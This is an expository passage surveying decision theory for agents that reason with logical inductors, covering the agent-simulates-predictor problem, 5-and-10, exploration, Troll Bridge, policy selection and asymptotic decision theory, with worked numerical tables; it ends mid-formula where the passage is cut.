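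Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the statement that day. A theorem prover for a theory such as PA publishes more theorems every day. Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders, and whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount, where "possible" means compatible with the theorems published so far. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

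The main guarantee is that if a fast program can detect a pattern to which statements are true, the prices come to follow that pattern, often long before the prover settles the statements. If they didn't, a trader could use the pattern to make money forever. For example, a logical inductor learns to give about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, provided that no fast method predicts such digits better.

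Each price also converges over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) sketches the reason. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents each time without limit. If PA neither proves nor refutes a statement, its price converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1.

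An algorithm can compute such prices. For any single trader, there are prices at which it doesn't trade. As the days pass, the algorithm merges more and more traders into one and sets prices at which the merged trader doesn't trade. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result theoretically interesting but impractical, because the algorithm wastes computing power and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. We can therefore say what an agent with an inductor does early or late in its computation, but not on which day the early stage ends.

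### One-boxing as evidence, early and late

The simplest agent that uses an inductor takes the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it:

The expected payoff given action a, written E[U | A = a], is the sum over all payoffs u of u × P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a).

This is the rule of evidential decision theory (EDT), which ranks actions by how good the news would be that one had taken them.

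Abram Demski (2017) sets up ASP for such an agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent and the predictor each run an inductor, and the agent runs its own for longer. The predictor fills the opaque box if it gives one-boxing a high enough probability, such as 95%. In the proof-based versions we had to compare axioms as well as time, but here only time matters, because an inductor with enough time learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems.

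The table gives invented probabilities for four states of the agent's inductor. In the early states, the agent has not yet computed the forecast and thinks the predictor is right 99% of the time. The last two columns give the expected payoff of each action.

| State of the inductor | Full, one-boxes | Full, two-boxes | Empty, one-boxes | Empty, two-boxes | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
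| Early, undecided | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.495 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Early, expects to two-box | 0.099 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.891 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Late, box empty | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Late, box full | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the first row, the probability of a full box given one-boxing is 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.005), or 0.99. In the second row, the agent is 90% sure that it will two-box, so it thinks the box is probably empty. The two expected payoffs don't change, because the agent's belief about the forecast still depends on its belief about its own action, so it revises both when it supposes that it one-boxes.

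In the late rows, the agent's inductor has derived the forecast from the predictor's computation, so the probability of a full box no longer depends on which action the agent supposes it takes. This is step 2 of Drescher's argument, expressed in prices. If the agent settles into two-boxing over a series of such problems, the predictor's inductor comes to assign two-boxing a high probability, even though it runs for less time than the agent's, and the agent keeps finding an empty box.

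The program and the payoffs are the same in all four rows, so the running time alone has changed the counterfactual. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* holds that a decision problem has a series of counterfactuals, one for each level of processing power, with none of them uniquely correct. This agrees with the relative view in the previous section. The practical difference is that an agent that knows about the series can ask which level it would do best to decide from.

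The link between the agent's choice and the box's contents can become too weak to justify one-boxing before any probability reaches 0 or 1. One-boxing is better only if the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds the probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. The probability of a full box given one-boxing can be at most P(full) / P(one-boxes). If the agent gives one-boxing a probability of 0.1, it will therefore two-box once P(full) falls below 0.0001. But if the agent grows surer that it will two-box and P(one-boxes) falls to a millionth, the same P(full) of 0.0001 no longer limits the conditional probability.

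### Why an unlikely action can have almost any value

Dividing by a tiny probability magnifies small errors. If P(A = a) is a millionth, changing P(U = u and A = a) by a millionth can move the conditional probability P(U = u | A = a) from 0 to 1.

The first obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) is that nobody observes the results of actions the agent doesn't take. In the paper's example, an agent faces the 5-and-10 problem every day, with payoffs scaled to 0.5 and 1. It takes the 5 if its inductor gives the 5 a higher conditional expected utility, and otherwise it takes the 10. With at least one logical inductor, the agent ends up taking the 5, even though the 10 is worth more.

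Garrabrant's inductor starts with one trader who owns most of the money. This trader bets that the payoff will be 0.5 if the agent takes the 5, and 0 if it takes the 10, using conditional contracts that lapse when their condition is false. A trader can build such a contract from ordinary shares. To bet at price p that the payoff will be 1 if the agent takes the 10, the trader buys one share in "the agent takes the 10 and the payoff is 1" and sells p shares in "the agent takes the 10". If the agent takes the 5, neither kind of share pays anything.

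The trader's bets about the 5 are accurate, so they lose nothing. Its bets about the 10 are wrong but are always called off, because the agent believes them and takes the 5. The trader keeps its money and makes the same bets the next day, and no other trader has enough money to move the price much. The false value for the 10 works like a spurious counterfactual, though no proof is involved. The market meets the criterion for a logical inductor because nobody can profit from correcting the price.

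A commenter on the post noted that agents with a halting oracle avoid the problem even without the chicken rule, so the fault may lie in the approximation. Sam Eisenstat agreed that ideas from provability can help. If the inductor respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to whatever the prover has already proved, the agent takes the 10. Once the prover has published "if the agent takes the 10, the payoff is 1", taking the 10 and receiving any other payoff has probability 0, so no trader can distort the ratio in the formula. But Eisenstat saw the example as illustrating a harder case, in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

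Another proposal was to give money to traders who bet that each action has at least some small probability. Eisenstat doubted this would work, because the dishonest trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10, not if the market merely expects it to. He also granted that a trader who owns most of the market's money is a worst case. Researchers consider such cases because an inductor's ordinary behaviour is so hard to analyse.

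The trap is easy to escape if the agent's conditional estimates come from an exact source instead of a market. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) observes that such an agent's estimates become perfect once it gives the 10 any positive probability, and uses this to define a variant of EDT that always takes the 10. An inductor's prices are approximate, so a tiny positive probability doesn't guarantee that they're accurate.

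### Exploring at random

The standard remedy is to make the agent explore by taking every action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, if the inductor gives an action a probability below a threshold ε, the agent takes that action at once. Otherwise, it compares expected utilities. This rule is the probabilistic analogue of the chicken rule, because it prevents the agent from being predictably averse to any action. The dishonest trader now loses its bets whenever the agent explores by taking the 10, and the agent learns to take the 10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

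An agent that explores with ε at 0.01 takes about 100 actions it considers bad in 10,000 decisions, and a single one could be a disaster. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017) describes an idea of Garrabrant's for reducing this risk, in which the rate of exploration falls to zero but the agent never stops exploring. The agent assigns a weight to every set of days that a fast program can pick out, and the weights add up to 1. On the kth day of a set with weight p, it explores with a probability of at least p/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without bound, and so does the expected number of explorations in each set. But learning can be extremely slow, because a weight of 0.1 guarantees only about 1.4 expected explorations in the first million days of a set.

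*A difficulty with density zero exploration* (2018) raised a technical problem with this scheme. The obvious way to keep exploration going relies on a trader who sells shares in the statement that the agent will explore. If the market learns only much later whether the agent explored, this trader's possible debts can grow without limit. The author later withdrew the post, saying it was still right but "not that relevant".

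Exploring less often doesn't help with Newcomb's problem. The agent can take an action because it expects the best result from it or because the exploration rule made it, and a predictor may foresee the first but not the second. *Predictable Exploration* (2017) points out that the agent learns from exploration what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, while the contents of the opaque box depend on what it does predictably.

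In Garrabrant's example, the agent gets slightly more for taking the 10 than the 5, but much more for being likely to take the 5. The payoff is (A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000, where A is 5 or 10 and P(A = 5) is the probability that the agent's own inductor assigns to its taking the 5. Because that inductor serves as the predictor, the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent.

| Agent's habit | Payoff for taking the 5 | Payoff for taking the 10 |
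|---|---|---|
| Almost always the 5 | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| Almost always the 10 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

On exploration days, P is the same whichever action the agent takes, because the inductor doesn't know in advance when the agent will explore. In each row, the agent therefore records 0.005 more for taking the 10. It learns to take the 10 and gets about 0.010, whereas an agent that reliably took the 5 would get 0.105. Something similar happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of about equal power that tries to imitate the agent. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent fails to foresee this and cooperates. The agent concludes that it gets more by defecting, and eventually both defect.

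In a variant called Troll Bridge, an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up if and only if the agent is crossing because of its exploration rule. If the agent starts out believing the bridge is dangerous, it crosses only when it explores, and every crossing confirms its belief. More exploration would only add evidence for the wrong conclusion.

A comment on *Predictable Exploration* describes exploration and the chicken rule as ways of cutting every connection between the agent's action and the things that predict it. If something still varies with the action, the agent can conclude that it controls that thing. The rule also cuts connections the agent would like to keep. In ASP, one of these is the predictor's short outline of how the agent decides, which could lead the predictor to fill the box.

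If the agent explored in a way the predictor could foresee, it would learn what reliable one-boxing earns. But if the agent's own inductor can also foresee the exploration, it gives the other action almost no probability, and the conditionals become unstable again. *Predictable Exploration* therefore suggests letting an earlier state of the inductor choose when to explore and what to try, an idea that leads to policy selection.

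### A bonus for unlikely actions

A smoother counterpart of the chicken rule came up in a forum discussion about whether an action that leads to a contradiction should count as infinitely good. One participant suggested that the agent choose the action a with the greatest value of

E[U | A = a] − T log Pr[A = a],

where T is a small positive number. Probabilities below 1 have negative logarithms, so the second term is a bonus, and it grows without limit as the probability of the action approaches zero. The chicken rule needs a proof that the agent won't take an action, but with the bonus it is enough that the agent is nearly sure. Benson-Tilsen's symbol ∞ had the same function at the top of the list of payoffs.

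Suppose that the agent in the 5-and-10 problem uses the dishonest trader's values, 0.5 for the 5 and 0 for the 10, and that T is 0.1 with natural logarithms. The agent prefers the 5 only while the probability of the 10 is more than e<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.0067, times that of the 5. If the inductor's probability for the 10 falls below this threshold, the bonus makes the agent take the 10, and the trader loses its bet. After the value of the 10 has risen to 1, the same calculation applies with the two actions swapped, and the agent takes the 5 on about 0.7% of days. With T at 0.05, this falls to about 0.005%.

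The agent's choices look random, although its program has no added source of randomness. The participant who made the proposal wanted T to shrink towards zero as the agent's computing power grows. They had at first expected the method to fail, because the agent's probability estimates were partly random in the framework then in use, and there seemed to be no way to stabilise them. The simple formula worked with a deterministic version of the estimates.

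The bonus gives unlikely actions meaningful values, but the agent still doesn't get the million in ASP. Once it has computed the forecast, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. With T at $100, the agent one-boxes about once in 22,000 rounds, so a predictor that requires a 95% probability of one-boxing leaves the box empty.

### Knowing something it would pay to ignore

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee every exploration. It is a version of counterfactual mugging, in which an agent gains in one case only if it would have accepted a loss in another. The agent knows a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predictor is far more powerful than the agent but doesn't know b. The payoff is (A + 100 × b × Q) / 1000, where Q is the predictor's probability that the agent would take the 5 if b were 0.

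| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Take the 5 if b = 0, the 10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

When b is 0, the agent has nothing to gain from the prediction, so it takes the 10. When b is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if b were 0, so it takes the 10 again. It gets 0.010 on average instead of 0.0575. Before it learned b, it would have liked to commit to taking the 5 when b is 0, so it would want to replace itself with an agent that follows a different decision theory. Garrabrant thinks such cases are common. A poker player gains by sometimes betting on a bad hand as if it were good, and a person who wants to keep secrets should act the same way whether or not they have any.

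Updateless decision theory solves the problem when b is an ordinary unknown, such as a coin toss. The agent chooses the policy that is best according to the probabilities it had before the toss. The difficulty Garrabrant raises is that a logical inductor has no comparable starting point to return to when the information comes from computing. Its early prices are poor, and it has none for many of the statements that matter later.

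Policy selection already goes back to an early state of the inductor, so it responds to both obstacles, but it has to rely on immature prices. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* addresses the missing prices by replacing the inductor's table of prices with an algorithm that can answer questions from the agent's future self, including questions the table would not have covered. Each question comes with a time limit, which might grow linearly, quadratically or exponentially with the number the question mentions. The limit matters in a mugging that depends on whether the nth digit of π is even or odd. If the earlier self has enough time to compute the digit, it is no longer ignorant of the answer, and the agent gains nothing by going back.

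### Hypotheses that keep their promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) instead do without values for untaken actions. They share Garrabrant's objection to using expected utility with a logical inductor. Random exploration would fix the problem, but they find it implausible that rationality requires acting at random. Their agents learn over a series of decision problems, and their standard of rationality refers only to the rewards that the agent actually receives.

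In every round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, such as all programs below some limit on running time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- **It does not overestimate.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
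- **It has tested what it rejects.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have followed its recommendation in some rounds, and the rewards in those rounds must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An auction produces such an agent. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances that add up without limit over time, so the agent keeps giving each one another chance. The total allowance per round falls to zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating its rewards on average in the long run. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, and Oesterheld and colleagues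 show that this extra time is necessary.

The Simplified Adversarial Offer shows how ignoring counterfactuals helps the agent. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would know which one it was about to choose, and would then prefer the other. The inductive agent avoids this contradiction because it needs to consider only the reward it receives. The hypothesis "take the first option and expect 0.5" always predicts the reward correctly, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates therefore rise to at least 0.5, and since it is not allowed to overestimate, it must take the first option in almost all rounds.

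The same argument covers Newcomb's problem. If some option gives a reward of at least L whenever the agent takes it, and a fast program can identify the option and L, then the agent's average reward is at least L in the long run. If the predictor is always right, the agent gets $1,000,000 whenever it one-boxes, so it learns to one-box.

The condition covers the rounds in which the agent is only testing a hypothesis, and these rounds cause a problem in ASP. Suppose the predictor is too weak to foresee which rounds are tests, and fills the box whenever the agent usually one-boxes. If a hypothesis recommends two-boxing with an estimated payoff of $1,001,000, the agent will receive that amount in every test. It then has no ground for rejecting the hypothesis, so steady one-boxing violates the second condition. Steady two-boxing satisfies both conditions because the box is empty, so two-boxing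 pays the $1,000 that the agent expects and every test of one-boxing pays nothing. The agent can therefore get the million in ASP only if the predictor can foresee the tests as well as the agent's usual choice.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues found a related limit for reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action from experience. If such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning it chooses only actions that are best given that the agent has that policy. When the box's contents depend on the policy and not on the individual choice, one-boxing isn't ratifiable, because an agent known to one-box could gain $1,000 by taking both boxes.

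### Agents that predict each other at equal power

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider two inductive agents that play a game against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier section, with 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects, each player can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting. They prove that play can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, including steady cooperation. This differs from the familiar result that the threat of later punishment keeps players cooperating, because each agent here cares only about the current round.

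Under the second condition, the agents can cooperate only if a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 2.5 fails its tests. The other agent must therefore often defect in the same rounds in which the first one tests defection. By the theorem, some pairs of agents do this, but two agents built separately might not, and mutual defection remains possible.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict one another and themselves. Unlike a dualistic agent such as AIXI, their embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, and it predicts its own actions along with everything else. It can therefore treat its actions as evidence about what similar agents do.

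Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks that a similar opponent will make the same choice as it does with probability q. Its expected payoff is 2q if it cooperates and 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q, if it defects, so it cooperates if q is greater than 0.75. Against an identical copy, q is 1 and both cooperate, whereas the causal agents of Soares and Fallenstein defect whatever they expect the opponent to do.

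The central assumption, called a grain of truth, is that the agent gives the true universe some positive probability. If it holds, the agent's predictions converge to the real probabilities, and the agents come to play what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to that agent's own beliefs. The assumption is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains other agents that are predicting this one, and two agents can't predict each other if a predictor has to be more powerful than whatever it predicts.

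Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program can consult the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. Suppose a program queries the oracle about its own action and then does the opposite. The oracle can answer "yes" half the time, which makes the program take each action half the time, so the answer is never wrong. With such an oracle, agents can include one another in their beliefs without either having to be larger than the other.

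These assumptions seem to remove the asymmetry behind ASP if the agents are of the same kind. One agent can't finish computing the other's choice while the other has only an outline of how the first decides. The correlation between their choices can then last until they act, as in the early rows of the table.

Making the predictor and the agent equally powerful is not enough to make the agent choose the better course. In Garrabrant's example with the payoff of 0.105, the predictor knows exactly what the agent knows, and the agent still takes the worse course. The agent can look up the predictor's probability, which is the same as its own, and hold it fixed while comparing actions. An agent that faces a copy of itself can't look up the copy's choice, because the same deliberation produces both choices.

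The assumptions also don't rule out a universe in which an embedded agent meets a much weaker predictor that reasons about the agent in outline or learns from its past behavior. The agent's beliefs would cover that universe too. If the agent could work out the prediction before choosing, its action would no longer be evidence about what is in the box, and ASP would return in its original form.

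## Choosing a policy before the prediction is known

In ASP, the agent compares its actions after working out the forecast, and by then two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. Several researchers have tried to make the agent decide earlier, while its reasoning still links the forecast to its choice and the predictor can still follow that reasoning. Each proposal must specify what the agent decides early and when.

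### Making the forecast unprovable

The chicken rule keeps an agent from proving what it will do, because the agent would respond to such a proof by doing the opposite. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Vladimir Nesov (2012) applies the same idea to other predictors. An agent with enough computing power simulates the predictor to learn what it predicts the agent will do, then does something else. Nesov calls this a diagonal step, after the argument that no program can decide for every program whether it halts. A sound predictor that predicts only what it can prove never makes a false prediction about such an agent, but it can't predict the agent's action at all.

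But an agent often wants others to predict it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents can cooperate if each proves that its own cooperation implies the other's. Nesov therefore wants to block proofs of "the other player cooperates" but allow proofs of "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates".

For the agent-simulates-predictor problem (ASP), Nesov has the predictor search only for a proof that the agent one-boxes, and forecast two-boxing if it finds none. He also gives the agent a rule to two-box if it finds a proof of at most M symbols that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. A sound predictor forecasts one-boxing only if the agent one-boxes, so a sound theory contains no proof that would trigger this rule. The agent therefore can't prove in M symbols or fewer that the box is full. It may still prove that the box is full if it one-boxes, and act on that.

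Slepnev asked whether the predictor would then predict two-boxing. Wei Dai raised the same concern, because an agent that searches far enough will find a proof that traces the predictor's computation step by step. Nesov answered that M is very small compared with what the agent could compute. The agent finds the conditional early and acts on it without ever reaching the proof that simulates the predictor.

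M has to be much smaller than the length of a written-out run, because one proof that the agent one-boxes is enough to show that the box is full. Suppose, with invented lengths, that such a proof would take 5,000 symbols and that the agent would need 15,000 symbols to check it within its own theory. If M is 20,000, the agent would find the check and two-box, so a sound predictor has no such proof and the box stays empty. If M is 10,000, the clause does not interfere, but the agent has to prove the conditional within that limit, and the predictor has to prove that the agent will act on it. Nesov listed a proof that both sides one-box as an open problem.

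Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat as opponents. Nesov had no complete algorithm, but suggested making all sorts of facts unprovable in general but provable once the agent assumes a particular action. This might be what it means to control a fact. Another reader noted that the limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it could lengthen the proofs it has to cover. Nesov agreed that this was possible.

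### Settling the output early

Alex Mennen's 2016 algorithm uses estimates instead of banning certain proofs. The agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and uses them to estimate its expected payoff from each possible output. It chooses an output soon enough that a predictor weaker than the agent can simulate the decision, predict that it will one-box, and fill the box.

The argument is less secure if the predictor has both stronger logic and more computing power. Such a predictor can work out what the agent will do, but the agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. Suppose the predictor would fill the box if its axioms were inconsistent, whatever the agent did. The agent might then reason as follows:

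1. If I two-box, either I have made a stupid mistake or the predictor's axioms are inconsistent.
2. I rarely make stupid mistakes, so the axioms are probably inconsistent if I two-box. Let r be the probability that they are.
3. Two-boxing then yields $1,001,000 with probability r and $1,000 otherwise, or $1,000,000r + $1,000 on average.
4. One-boxing yields at most $1,000,000. Two-boxing is therefore better if r is greater than 0.999.

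An agent that trusts itself this much two-boxes. If the axioms are consistent, the predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, and the agent's trust in itself is misplaced.

A commenter asked for a clean proof that the algorithm one-boxes in this case, but Mennen had none. Mennen first saw the problem as a possible concern and later as a serious one. The algorithm seems to behave well only if the agent doesn't trust itself too much, but an agent needs to trust its later choices to carry out a plan over many steps. Mennen wanted to replace the conditional estimates with something closer to counterfactuals, but had no coherent way to define them.

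The algorithm also needs changes if the agent has to report the forecast along with its choice of boxes. It can choose the boxes early, but it can't report the forecast correctly until it has simulated the predictor. Mennen suggested that the agent divide its output into parts early and consider choosing each part separately. The agent could leave the simulation to a simple subroutine to make it easier to prove things about its own output. Mennen had no good answer for a variant in which the result of the simulation serves as a key.

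### Choosing a rule instead of an action

Demski's policy selection, the proposal in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, lets the agent use what it learns later. A policy here is a program that reads the state of the agent's logical inductor and returns an action. The agent proceeds in four steps:

1. Run the inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n.
2. Use its prices to estimate the payoff of each policy on a list.
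3. Choose the policy with the highest estimate, except for occasional pseudorandom exploration.
4. Run the inductor for n steps in all, give its state to the chosen policy, and take the action that the policy returns.

The list of policies grows with n so that the best policy eventually appears on it, but it has to grow slowly. If it grew too fast, most of the estimates could be poor at any given time, and the agent would tend to choose policies it had overrated. With a slowly growing list, if the policies near the top were consistently overrated, a trader could profit by betting against all of them, which keeps the estimates accurate in the long run.

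In ASP, the agent chooses its policy before it knows the forecast, and the predictor has time to compute which policy the agent will choose, so the forecast depends on the policy. If the predictor fills the box when it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the best policy one-boxes just over 95% of the time, randomizing with sentences that the inductor can't predict. Its average payoff is nearly $1,000,050, because it also takes the $1,000 in almost 5% of rounds. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to the probability, the best policy always one-boxes. An agent that one-boxes with probability q gets $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − q) on average, which is greatest when q is 1.

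Demski describes a similar problem in which a creator wants an agent to plant flowers. The creator gives the agent some arbitrary goal, reads its code carefully, and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Suppose never running is worth 0 to the agent, running and planting is worth 8, and running without planting is worth 10. An agent that already knows it is running has no reason to plant. An agent that chooses its policy before it can infer that it is running expects 8 from planting and 0 from refusing, because the creator won't run an agent that refuses.

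But the agent may infer that it exists before it chooses a policy, because its inductor might start with axioms about the agent itself or with data from its sensors. In that case, the agent chooses too late. Whether policy selection works therefore depends on how the programmer supplies these facts.

Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", and notes that in practice it depends on a careful choice of f. He still thinks it deserves recognition because it solves more problems at once than any other trick he knows of. For example, the agent learns to take the 10 in the 5-and-10 problem, because exploring with whole policies eventually corrects its estimates.

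### A failure that an earlier choice doesn't prevent

Policy selection seems to fail on Troll Bridge, where a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of its exploration rule. The agent would like to cross safely, and an explosion is the worst outcome. Even an agent that starts out believing it can cross safely eventually stops crossing:

1. Suppose that PA proves "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up", and that the inductor has seen the proof by the time the agent chooses a policy.
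2. Suppose that the agent crosses anyway. If the inductor has run long enough to be nearly consistent, it rates crossing as bad, so the agent must be exploring.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge. So if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up.
4. Lines 1 to 3 show that a proof of the statement would make it true. PA can follow this argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves the statement.
5. Once the inductor has taken account of the proof, the agent crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge each time.

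As with Slepnev's spurious proofs, the prediction is correct because the agent acts on it. A slower-growing f only postpones the failure, because as long as f keeps growing, the inductor eventually has the proof before the agent chooses.

Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and a commenter doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial money insisted on crossing. The person who replied said that this trader loses its influence at once if prices jump to 100% as soon as the prover publishes a theorem. They added that an inductor whose prices approach 100% more gradually might block line 2, but that they would be surprised if it did.

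### Models with a slot for the agent

Asymptotic decision theory compares whole agents instead of policies chosen by an early inductor. Alex Appel revised it in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018). Its agent has a finite list of models called embedders. An embedder is a program with a slot for an agent, and it returns the payoff that this agent would get. In every round, the agent does the following:

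1. It puts itself into the slot of each embedder, and rejects the embedder if the expected payoff differs from the payoff it expects in reality by more than a small tolerance. Appel calls this the reality filter.
2. For each remaining embedder, it finds the agent from a list of simple ones that the inductor expects to do best there.
3. It picks the embedder that promises the most and copies the agent that does best in it.

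For ASP, the embedder that represents the problem puts "always one-box" or "always two-box" in the slot, and the predictor forecasts whichever agent is there. "Always one-box" gets $1,000,000 and "always two-box" gets $1,000, so an agent that learns to use this embedder converges to one-boxing. It doesn't need to explore, so it avoids the misleading evidence that unpredictable exploration produces.

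The result depends on which other embedders are on the list. A second embedder might put the simple agent in charge of the action but have the predictor forecast the real agent. It also passes the reality filter, since it gives the right payoff when the real agent is in the slot. If the predictor puts $1,000,000q in the box, where q is the probability that the real agent one-boxes, this embedder assigns $1,000,000q + $1,000 to two-boxing, while the first assigns $1,000,000 to one-boxing. The agent therefore prefers to one-box when q is below 0.999 and to two-box when q is above it. It can't settle on either, so q stays near 0.999 and the agent gets about $999,001, which is only a small loss.

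It can be larger in other games. Appel describes a game of Chicken between two copies of the agent. One embedder puts the simple agent in both drivers' seats, and another puts it in only one. Again both embedders pass the filter, and each undermines itself once the agent relies on it. In the stable outcome Appel found, the agent switches unpredictably between the embedders and gets less than either predicts. Appel wasn't sure this was the only stable outcome.

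Asymptotic decision theory has other weaknesses:

- **Optimism.** With an infinite list, the agent can go on making the same mistake. If pressing a button always gives an electric shock, there is always another embedder on which the shocks stop after the next press.
- **Single choices.** The agent optimises each choice separately, so it doesn't naturally handle sequences of choices.
- **Counterfactual mugging.** The agent doesn't pay. A commenter suggested using a little computation to choose which agent to imitate and a lot to run that agent, which is close to policy selection.

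The original theory came with a proof that its agent does at least as well as every agent on its list. Appel found an error in the proof and tried to show, with an example, that the revised agent can do badly. A predictor forecasts which of two boxes the agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny and worth $10 in itself. If the agent takes the shiny box 50.5% of the time, always taking the plain box would earn $505 on average, and so would always taking the shiny one. The agent itself gets only the occasional $10, or $5.05 on average. (Appel's figures, $502.50 and $5.025, are slightly too low.)

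One of the theory's inventors accepted that the proof contained an error but replied that nobody could build this example against the original version. The original result concerns the limit as the filter's tolerance shrinks to zero, and a program may be unable to compute what the agent does in that limit. Appel agreed, and also conjectured that the revised agent does as well as the listed agents if no embedder gives it reason to wish it had optimised for a different embedder. Attempts to prove or refute the conjecture had failed.

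### A predictor that runs for a million steps

An example shows why it matters so much when the agent chooses its policy. Suppose the predictor runs for 10<sup>6</sup> steps and the agent has time for far more than 10<sup>8</sup>. The agent can choose its policy after 10<sup>3</sup>, 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>8</sup> steps. The probabilities below are invented, and each is the probability the agent assigns to the box being full, given the policy it chooses.

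| Steps before choosing | Full box, given one-boxing | Full box, given two-boxing | Expected from one-boxing | Expected from two-boxing | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>3</sup> | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 10<sup>5</sup> | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 10<sup>8</sup> | 0 | 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

After 10<sup>3</sup> steps, the inductor has not yet learned that the forecast depends on the policy. Two-boxing looks $1,000 better, so the agent chooses it. The predictor can easily run the same steps, so it foresees this choice and leaves the box empty. The agent loses the million even though it chose before the forecast was known, because it knew too little about the problem.

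After 10<sup>5</sup> steps, the inductor has learned that the predictor is reliable but hasn't derived its forecast. The agent then chooses to one-box regardless of what it learns later. The predictor has enough time to simulate this choice, so it fills the box.

After 10<sup>8</sup> steps, the inductor has derived the predictor's forecast, and the agent two-boxes as in Drescher's story. The predictor can't run the agent's policy selection, but it predicts the choice without working out every detail and leaves the box empty.

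Choosing a policy just after 10<sup>6</sup> steps carries a further risk. An inductor may need many times 10<sup>6</sup> steps to derive the result of a run of that length, so an agent that chooses after 5 × 10<sup>6</sup> steps may still prefer one-boxing. But the predictor can't finish simulating that choice. Unless the predictor can foresee the choice in some other way, it leaves the box empty, and the agent one-boxes and gets nothing.

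The agent also misses some payoffs if it uses only its early beliefs. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* solves ASP with an agent that judges its actions by an early state of its inductor. The paper then adds a payoff that sometimes rewards two-boxing. Suppose two-boxing brings a bonus of $1,500,000 if a statement Y is true, Y is true in 10% of rounds, and checking this takes 10<sup>7</sup> steps. After 10<sup>5</sup> steps, the agent expects an average bonus of only $150,000 from two-boxing. If it has to choose then, it always one-boxes and never gets the bonus.

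A policy can wait for the answer about Y, but the predictor can't compute Y within its 10<sup>6</sup> steps. It can only work out how often the policy one-boxes. The best policy then depends on how the predictor fills the box:

| Policy | One-boxes | Average payoff, amount proportional to probability | Average payoff, box filled at 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
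| Two-box whenever Y is true | 90% | $1,050,100 | $150,100 |
| Two-box in half the rounds when Y is true | 95% | $1,025,050 | $1,075,050 |

With the 95% threshold, an agent that takes every bonus becomes too unpredictable and loses the million in every round. It does better by ignoring half of what it learns about Y.

*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* tries to combine early and late beliefs in a single formula instead. If k is the early stage and n the late one, the value of action a is the sum over all values y of

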